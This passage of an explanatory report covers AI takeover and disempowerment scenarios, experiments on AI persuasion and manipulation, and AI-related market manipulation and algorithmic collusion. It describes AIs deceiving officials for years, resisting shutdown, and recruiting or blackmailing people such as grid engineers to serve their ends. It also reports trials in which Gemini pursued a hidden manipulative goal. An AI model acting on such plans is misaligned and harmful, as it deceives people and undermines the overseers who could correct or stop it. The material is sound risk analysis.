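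*AI 2027* does not require the AI to survive a collapse, which makes it the more convincing story about how replacement could happen, though not necessarily a likely one. Its authors wrote that the timing was close to their single most probable case, and that their median dates for powerful AI were somewhat later. The plot also requires the AI to spend years deceiving nearly everyone who matters without making a serious mistake.

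### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, these institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to influence them. These losses of influence can reinforce each other, for example if companies that have grown rich with few employees use their money to get laws that favor them.

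David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, similarly said in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand over more and more power to AI as it automates the economy. In a survey response in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author described the sudden and gradual routes as leading to the same end, in which people are powerless and may die out. The co-author thought this could be more likely than not.

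Hendrycks and colleagues describe the competitive pressure behind the gradual route. A manager who doesn't use AI loses business to one who does, and a general who refuses it commands a weaker army. AI writes emails at first, then runs departments, and later whole supply chains. Each decision to hand over more work seems sensible because it saves time or money, but eventually people have forgotten how to do the work and cannot remove the AI without risking collapse.

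Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, compared AI to climate change in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). He worried about a "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and people's power to act, and he did not think it required superintelligence. His colleague Jonathan Welburn feared a world in which the owners of capital hold all the wealth and make all the decisions. But he thought this would be temporary, even if it lasted long enough to harm people for generations, because people could still change their policies.

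Physical dependence gives some support to Welburn's view, because companies and governments have a reason to keep people reasonably content if AI still needs tens of millions of them to dig, build and repair. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies most easily to jobs that software can do. People might lose most of their influence over decisions but keep some through physical work until robots became good enough to replace them. The gradual route can therefore begin without robots, but it probably needs them to finish.

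### What wages already do

In most of these scenarios, the AI gets physical work done much as companies do today. A technician replaces a broken server because her employer pays her. Her employer has a contract to keep the data centre running, the data centre's operator has a contract with an electricity company, and courts will enforce both. She does not need to know what the server is doing, let alone approve of it. Wages, contracts and law already lead millions of people to maintain this infrastructure, and an AI in control could leave that system in place and keep paying them.

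A hidden AI could get physical work done without employing anyone, because the price of renting a server would include a small share of the wages of the technician, the grid engineer and the people who made the chips. Karnofsky points out that customers seldom have to appear in person to rent computing power, and that an AI could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency. Property law might also protect the AI if a human ally owned the building, since the police would normally need evidence of a crime before they could search it.

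An AI that ruled openly would have a much larger wage bill. Suppose it depended on 30 million workers, which is one reading of Cotra's guess, and each cost $30,000 a year. The total would be $900 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output. Both inputs are rough, and the bill would be higher if it included everyone who supplies and supports those workers. But many of these people also serve other customers, who would keep paying their share. The AI could probably earn the rest by selling useful services, as AI companies hope to do.

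If an attack killed a large part of the population, wages would soon be worthless because shops would be empty, and the survivors would have more urgent things to do than repair servers. The agent in *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore cannot rely on paid labour after it attacks. Agent-5 can use paid labour for years, but only because it keeps the human economy healthy.

People's willingness to do ordinary jobs is also weak evidence about how they would behave under a ruler they feared or hated. Some would stay because they had families to feed. Others might refuse to work or actively resist.

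### How people could stop the work

Strikes have brought down governments. In May 1974, opponents of power-sharing in Northern Ireland called a general strike, and power station workers cut the electricity. The power-sharing government collapsed within two weeks. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike against the German occupation, but the Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run the trains they needed most. They also blocked food shipments to the west of the country, which helped cause a famine.

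The Germans had replacement workers and were willing to let people go hungry. An AI ruler might have both advantages. It would need only enough robots to keep some power stations and data centres running until the strikers gave in. Robots could therefore strengthen an AI's control over people long before they made it self-sufficient. The AI could also pay loyal workers more. If the AI were hidden, people would not know there was anything to strike against.

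Sabotage takes fewer people than a strike, so it is harder to prevent. An AI that relied on human maintenance would have to let thousands of people near its equipment, and any of them might damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some essential parts of a power grid can take years to replace. But sabotaging the grid would also cut off electricity to the saboteurs' own families, and an AI spread over many sites would lose only part of its computing power. An AI ruler could also watch its workers closely, using the same surveillance methods that Hendrycks and colleagues warn could let a totalitarian government hold power indefinitely.

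Rival states are a stronger check, because a foreign government can attack without help from the AI's workers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries already have good reason to sabotage any rival project that might produce an overwhelmingly powerful AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, which are large and easy to see from space.

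This check could fail in several ways. A government may find it difficult to work out what it is dealing with. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, so that they could decide how to deal with other countries. A rival might also help the AI. The US officials in *AI 2027* fear this more than an AI acting alone, and the scenario compares it to Hernán Cortés's destruction of the Aztec capital with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. Later in the story, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart make a deal. Karnofsky likewise expects a balance of power between countries to give little protection if their AIs are willing to cooperate against people.

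Shutting down a dangerous AI may be the simplest answer early on. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause people to lose control of them. For that to happen, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to switch it off, a list that does not include robots or chip factories.

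Switching an AI off becomes harder as people come to depend on it. If it ran hospitals, food distribution and the army, a government that turned it off might kill many of its own citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to shutting down a power grid, which is possible but would do enormous damage. By then the AI and the people would depend on each other. People could still stop the AI by walking away from the power stations, but they would also hurt themselves. To keep them working, the AI would only need to convince them that living under its rule was better than the alternative.

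The table compares what the scenarios need. The column for fabs counts only those that an AI could run without people.

| Scenario | Robots | Fabs | Money | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by disease, in RAND's 2025 study | People could help at first; robots or a substitute needed to reach the last survivors | Only if its existing chips would fail before it finished | Not among the four requirements | Must get people's help or deceive them |
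| Control first, in the Observatory's reply | None at first, if people enforce its orders | None while people make its chips | Enough to hire people, perhaps stolen | Threats or false stories that end resistance |
| A huge population of AIs, in Cold Takes | Few at first, many for a final conflict | None at first | Enough to rent servers and buy property | Enough to win some human allies |
| Rogue agent, in Hendrycks and colleagues | Hijacked robots for the attack, many more to rebuild | Needed soon after the attack | Stolen, and of little use afterwards | Very little |
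| Agent-5, in Kokotajlo and Lifland | A whole robot economy before the attack | Needed before the attack | Supplied by its makers, governments and trade | Years of trust from people in power |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | None to begin, probably many by the end | None while people make the chips | Ordinary business income | None beyond ordinary business and politics |

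## Experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

Most of the scenarios above need an AI that can get people to help it. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in randomised trials with tens of thousands of people. In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI that argues for one side, and then rate it again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat about something neutral instead. The AI's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

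### Debaters and fundraisers

The June 2026 trials that Clark summarised are the most demanding so far, because the AIs had to compete with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three of its four experiments covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

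The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AIs moved it. Both figures are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
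| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them studied the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

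The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI that had to persuade a technician over the phone might lose much of this advantage, because people can't listen as fast as they can skim text.

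In the last experiment, each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give, and those who gave were more generous.

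These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments repeated their ratings, typically ten months after the conversation. The AIs' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

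The fading of persuasive effects matters more for control than for harm. If an AI needs someone to do one damaging thing, she can do it before she changes her mind. But an AI that needs her to maintain a power station for twenty years would have to keep persuading her, or give her some other reason to stay. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

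### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), explains where this ability comes from. The researchers had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. They varied the models' size, training, instructions and knowledge of the participant, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

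Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI changed the later stages of the model's training between August 2024 and March 2025.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. Their best method used a second model, which had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models. One of them, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop, improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Having models imitate the most successful past conversations did not make them reliably more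 persuasive.

Instructions mattered about as much. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument to fit the listener's values.

Tailoring the argument to the individual helped very little. Models gained an average of 0.4 points from knowing a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases their age, politics and other details. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages aimed at particular kinds of American were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues,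 2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. These results don't show how persuasive an AI could be if it had ten years of someone's private email.

All the successful methods tended to put more factual claims into the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness between the versions Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025.

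Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across all the models, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, according to an automated check whose results closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, its accuracy fell to 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims made with such combinations were inaccurate.

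The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce many claims may make false ones because it runs short of true ones.

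In the 2026 trials, people were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener felt the persuader had lied. This makes it harder in practice to tell persuasion from manipulation. Someone who changes her mind because of 37 claims, ten of them false, has been misled even if nobody meant to deceive her.

### Voters who knew what the AI wanted

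*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The shift was small, but Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. Lin and colleagues also ran trials before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

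The effect was much larger, over 10 points, when the subject was a vote in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had firm opinions about Trump, and probably far fewer had thought much about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, the results for candidates are a better guide to how well an AI would persuade a grid engineer who has already decided not to sabotage her employer.

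These voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Knowing this may not help people resist much. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. When the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief in the theories still fell by about 9 points out of 100. When the AI had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by nearly 12 points. Neither drop was detectably different from the drop after an ordinary conversation. Every version except one without facts very probably kept at least half of the usual effect.

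An AI with good arguments might therefore not need to hide what it wanted. But the people in these conversations had nothing to lose by being convinced, and the facts supported the AI's position. An AI that asked for help taking over a power grid would have a much weaker case.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion is useful to an AI only if people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI, lasting about seven minutes on average, increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

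Of the eight strategies the AI used in the second experiment, supplying information about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures. It still increased signing by 16.2 points. A combined strategy, in which the AI could draw on all the others, increased signing most, by 23.7 points. The other strategies included getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act, and starting with small commitments before asking for larger ones.

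Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI looking for helpers might therefore have more success seeking out sympathetic people than converting opponents. This fits Karnofsky's idea that AIs would recruit human allies, some of whom might want them to win.

The same study also tested whether the AI could persuade people to make an effort. Participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Talking with the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. The test used a single, rather dull task, but it suggests that an AI that can persuade people to sign a petition may not be able to persuade them to work for it.

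AIs can strongly influence choices that matter little to the person choosing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had about 2,000 people each choose a book in one of five experimental conditions. If they had picked at random, 20 per cent would have chosen a sponsored title. The share who did ranged from 22.4 to 61.1 per cent across the conditions.

### Tests of manipulation

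Most of these trials asked the AI to argue, but few measured whether it argued fairly. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, studied manipulation specifically, which they define as deliberately bypassing a person's ability to reason. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements.

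The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier of two investment funds, and told to use manipulative techniques. The second group talked to Gemini with the same kind of goal, but the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Instead of talking to an AI, the third group read a set of cards that favoured one side.

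The team then used another AI to look for eight techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The version of Gemini that was told to manipulate used at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of its replies. The other version, which had not been asked to use them, did so in 8.8 per cent.

Both versions of Gemini usually changed people's minds about policy and investments more often than the cards did. In the investment task, people who had talked to Gemini were also more likely to stake some of their bonus on the plan they had chosen. But manipulating more did not usually help. The two versions did about equally well on policy, and the manipulative version had a clear advantage in only a few results, such as getting people to reverse their preference for a supplement. On some measures in the health task, an AI was no better than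 the cards, and the version without instructions to manipulate was worse at strengthening the preferences people already had.

Some techniques may have made the AI less persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while attacks on an outside group and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt because a conversation was already going badly.

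Results also varied between countries, and those from India usually differed from those from both Britain and the United States. An AI that had practised on people in one country might therefore have to learn again before approaching people in another. That would somewhat strengthen AI Impacts' point that the specialists an AI needs live in many countries.

### How near the trials come to a first attempt

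The trials mostly bear on one of the two parts of zero-shot manipulation, which is manipulation that works at the first attempt on the people concerned. In most of them, the AI had never spoken to the participant before and had only a few minutes to make its case, but it often succeeded. In that sense, AI systems can already persuade strangers at the first attempt.

But the researchers had practised on other people first. The instructions for the 2026 debating trials came from the study of nearly 77,000 people the year before, and the fundraising strategy came from the petition experiments. The researchers also had a great advantage, because participants told them at the end of each conversation how much they had changed their minds. An AI in the wild might practise in the same way, but without that feedback.

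The manipulation experiments are much further from real life. Participants had volunteered and were paid, so the AI did not have to get their attention or explain who it was. Google DeepMind did deceive its participants, who thought they were testing an investment service or a health platform, but the funds and supplements were fictitious and participants could lose only a small bonus. At the end, they watched a video explaining what had happened to them and had to pass a quiz on it.

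Each participant in the trials also faced one persuader alone, with nobody arguing the other side. In an election, each side answers the other, and Vargiu and Nai point out that voters can also stop listening. A technician who received a strange request at work could ask a colleague, call her manager or look up the rule, and her employer may also require a second person to approve anything dangerous.

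Hackenburg and colleagues mention other limits in their 2026 paper. Their persuaders and participants were strangers, and an AI might not have the same lead over people the listener already knows and trusts. An AI would also have to get past the logins and identity checks that protect many messaging systems. But the trials may understate what an AI could do over months, because a chatbot that had helped the technician with her work every day for a year would no longer be a stranger to her.

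### Winning over fifty engineers

An AI can be very good at persuading people in general and still fail to persuade the ones it needs. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people an AI approaches agree to help it. The percentage is invented. If the AI approaches 100,000 people, it can expect

100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000 helpers.

That would be plenty for renting servers, opening bank accounts or receiving parcels, since it hardly matters which 5,000 people they are.

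Now suppose that the AI needs fifty particular engineers, because each one looks after a part of the power grid that nobody else understands. If each decides independently and has the same 5 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all fifty agree is

0.05^50 ≈ 9 × 10^−66,

which is zero for all practical purposes. The AI is equally persuasive in both cases, but in the second it can't choose its helpers.

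Payment would make each engineer more likely to accept, but the increase would have to be very large. If each had a 90 per cent chance of accepting, the chance of getting all fifty would be only about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 60 per cent. Employers do not face this problem, because they can hire somebody else when the first candidate refuses.

Redundancy, meaning that several people could do each job, would help the AI far more. Suppose there were 100 suitable engineers for each of the fifty positions, and the AI asked them one at a time until somebody agreed. The chance of filling any one position would be

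1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 per cent,

and the chance of filling all fifty would be about 74 per cent. An AI that could train newcomers quickly, as Kokotajlo imagines for construction workers, would be in this stronger position. So would one that spent years helping companies to write down what their experts know.

The plan would be hard to hide, because the AI would have to approach about 1,000 people to fill the fifty positions, and about 950 would refuse. If each of those 950 had only a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be about 39 per cent. If each had a one in a hundred chance, it would be less than one in 10,000. A job advertisement that did not reveal the employer would avoid this problem, since applicants would have nothing odd to report.

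Coercion could make refusal worse for the victim, but it also gives them a strong reason to go to the police. Coercion would be most useful against somebody in charge. Fifty engineers at the same company do not decide independently, and most of them will follow a plausible order from their manager. If the AI could get all fifty to cooperate by winning over or blackmailing their manager, its chance of success would be close to 5 per cent instead of almost zero. However, one engineer who became suspicious could warn the other forty-nine.

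No trial has measured the 5 per cent figure. The petition experiments come closest, but signing a petition for animal welfare is legal, takes a minute and may make people feel good. Researchers would need to test how many people would break an important rule at work because an AI asked them to, and an ethics committee would probably not allow a realistic version of that experiment. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low in their own experiments because causing real harm would be indefensible. Better evidence may have to come from incidents outside the laboratory in which an AI has asked people for help.

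### Manipulation in safety rules

Regulators and some AI companies treat manipulation by AI as a danger even when the AI has no robots. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities when the systems cause significant harm or are likely to. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats harmful manipulation as a risk in itself. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both documents define such manipulation mainly by its results, so whether the AI could survive without people makes no difference.

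Google DeepMind's researchers take a broader view and count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails, partly because a company can check for attempts before it releases a model. Google DeepMind included early results from these experiments in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed manipulation or related risks in published documents.

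The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for, listed persuasion as one of four main categories of risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the number of tracked categories to three and left persuasion out.

The likely reason is a new test for what belongs in the framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion is measurable, at least in the laboratory. Its harm is harder to describe as immediate or irreversible because most of the effect on opinions wears off within a year, although money that a victim sends to a fraudster may never be recovered.

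OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle the risks of persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mostly concern what customers do with a model, so they are less suited to an AI that persuades people for its own purposes, especially inside the company that built it.

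Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the change. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an online commentary, accepted parts of the new framework but not dropping persuasion entirely. It also criticised defending only against attacks that somebody can describe in detail. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the update overall but complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). His complaint was a general one, but it matters for persuasion too, as the small Llama model in the 2025 trials shows.

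## Market manipulation and financial disruption

An AI would not need robots or chip factories to attack a market, because it would use computers that banks, funds and exchanges already run. A false headline can move a stock market in seconds, since many trading programs react to news and prices without a person's approval. The damage might not last, as markets have recovered from some very sudden falls within an hour.

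### How software can move a price

On an exchange, traders post offers to buy or sell a certain quantity at a certain price. Someone who wants to sell immediately has to accept the highest offers to buy. A large sell order uses those up and moves on to lower ones, so the price drops until new buyers arrive. A market is liquid if it has enough offers near the current price to absorb large orders.

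Automated trading can deepen a fall in prices. One program sells to limit its owner's losses, which pushes the price down to the level at which another program sells. Programs that normally offer to buy may withdraw their offers because the price is moving too fast. This can happen even if each program is following a sensible rule.

Traders who practice spoofing mislead others about supply and demand by placing large orders that they plan to cancel before anyone accepts. If the orders are to sell, other traders lower their prices, and the spoofer profits from the change. Honest traders also cancel orders routinely, so a prosecutor has to show that the spoofer intended to cancel from the start. That would be harder if a learning program had discovered the tactic by itself.

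False news changes what traders think an asset is worth. A program that scans headlines can sell before anyone checks the story, and programs that follow only prices may then sell too.

Trading programs could also collude without deceiving anyone. In tacit collusion, competitors never make an agreement, but each learns that it earns more by not competing too hard.

Finally, many firms might rely on the same AI model. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 funds each have a 5 per cent chance of selling heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, about five will sell, and the chance that 20 or more do so is about one in ten million. If they all follow one model, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 sell together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that firms using the same few models or data sets may hold similar investments and sell them at the same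 moment, even if each firm manages its own risks well. The Bank adds that AI might make markets safer by helping firms prepare for sudden price changes.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented example of trading programs feeding on each other took 36 minutes. According to the official inquiry, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the main US share indices were already down by more than 4 per cent that afternoon. They fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and then rebounded. (The CFTC and SEC are the US regulators of futures and of shares.)

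The inquiry traced the fall to one very large sale. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The seller used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

This rule worked badly once high-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that in 14 seconds these traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program's limit depended on volume, so this trading allowed it to sell faster even though few new buyers had appeared.

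By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and less than 1 per cent of the morning's offers to buy were left. Duffy (2010), who ran the company that owns the exchange, told Congress that sales of just 1,100 contracts in the last half-second of the fall lowered the price by 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent.

An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price rose by 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares kept falling for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

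Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records showing which account made each trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last good offers before slower traders could reach them. They thought such events shake confidence for a while but probably do little to stop markets from directing money where it is useful. Some individuals did lose money permanently, such as investors whose shares sold automatically for half their earlier price, because that drop fell short of the 60 per cent threshold for cancelling trades.

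False orders may also have contributed to the crash. In April 2015, US prosecutors brought 22 charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. Encyclopedia.pub records that just before the crash he placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, though experts still disagree about how much his orders mattered. An AI could place such orders with an ordinary computer and a trading account.

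### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account to post a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. US share indices fell by about 1 per cent within minutes. Reuters estimated that the S&P 500 had lost $136.5 billion in value, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Oil prices also fell, and investors moved money into US government bonds.

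The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false, and the White House also denied it. Prices recovered almost at once, and the S&P 500 ended the day up 1.04 per cent, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). The market therefore suffered no lasting loss, but people who sold in the panic and bought back later lost money to whoever had bought from them.

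Some traders blamed automatic trading for the speed of the fall. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) quotes the media researcher Tero Karppi, who expected "unpredictable consequences" when computers trade on what spreads through Twitter faster than people can respond. The hacker did not need to write well, because traders trusted the account. An AI attempting the same thing would need the ability to break into a trusted account more than the persuasive skill measured in experiments.

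This false story was also unusually easy to disprove, because reporters work inside the White House. A false report that a bank had hidden large losses might take days to refute, and the bank's customers could withdraw their money in the meantime.

### Swings in the price of AI shares

The clearest recent AI-related cases involve shares in AI companies, not AI systems that trade. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. A cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had made investors doubt that AI would need so many expensive chips. The shares rose by about 9 per cent the next day and passed their earlier price by the end of June. Investors changed their minds about Nvidia's future without any false information being involved.

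Larger swings have continued. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that since July investors had repeatedly changed how much they expected AI companies to earn. These changes, war in the Middle East and worries about government debt contributed to volatile markets. Existing weaknesses amplified some of the price changes. In France, for example, hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing seem to have helped push up the government's borrowing costs. But the effects on other markets were limited, and the British financial system coped well.

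These cases show that markets can absorb large and sudden shocks. They are weaker evidence that markets could absorb a deliberate attack, because an attacker could wait until markets were already fragile, as they were on the day of the flash crash, and strike again before they recovered.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

The evidence on collusion comes from simulations. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs would learn to collude without being told to and with no way to communicate.

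Their simulated market has a single asset. In each round, the asset has a true value *v*, which a few informed traders know. Each of them decides how much to buy or sell. Another group trades at random, and a third buys more when the price is low. A market maker cannot see *v* or tell who placed which order, so it sets the price *p* from the total. An informed trader who buys *x* units makes a profit of

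(*v* − *p*) × *x*.

Informed traders therefore have a reason to be cautious. If they buy a lot when the true value *v* is high, the market maker raises the price towards *v*, and they earn less on each unit. Their combined profit would be highest if they all held back, but each could earn more by buying a little more while the others did so.

Dou and colleagues replaced these informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of scores, one for every order it could place in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price and the current true value. After each round it updates the score of the order it placed:

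new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and ρ sets how much weight it gives later profits. Early on, the program often chooses orders at random, but over a very large number of rounds it shifts to choosing the order with the highest score. The researchers then compared the programs' profits with the profits calculated for traders who compete and for traders who act as a cartel.

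The programs earned more than competing traders would, and they did so in two ways. When there was little random trading, the last price showed whether a rival had traded aggressively. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively too, which removed the rival's gain, so they all learned to trade cautiously. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not detect a rival's aggressive trading from the price, but they still became cautious. A large order sometimes lost money by chance, after which the program gave it a low score and stopped trying it, so it never learned that such orders would have been profitable on average. All the programs made the same mistake because they learned by the same method. Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

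In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". The distinction may matter a great deal in court, but it matters less to other investors, who get worse prices either way. The extra profits also aren't just the reward for ordinary caution, since the competing traders in the comparison are cautious too.

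The simulation leaves out much of what might break up such an arrangement. New traders can't enter to take a share of the profits, regulators can't investigate, and the rules of the market never change. The programs also learn very slowly. If each round took a minute of normal trading hours, a million rounds would take about ten years. A company could train its programs in a simulated market first, but what they learned there might not work against real competitors.

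The simulation also leaves out borrowing, so it can't show whether collusion would make a crash more likely. Collusion directly harms the market by making prices less informative and ordinary investors pay a little more. This harm is steady but probably not catastrophic. The result is more worrying for supervision, because it suggests that collusion can arise even when every firm has told its software only to make money.

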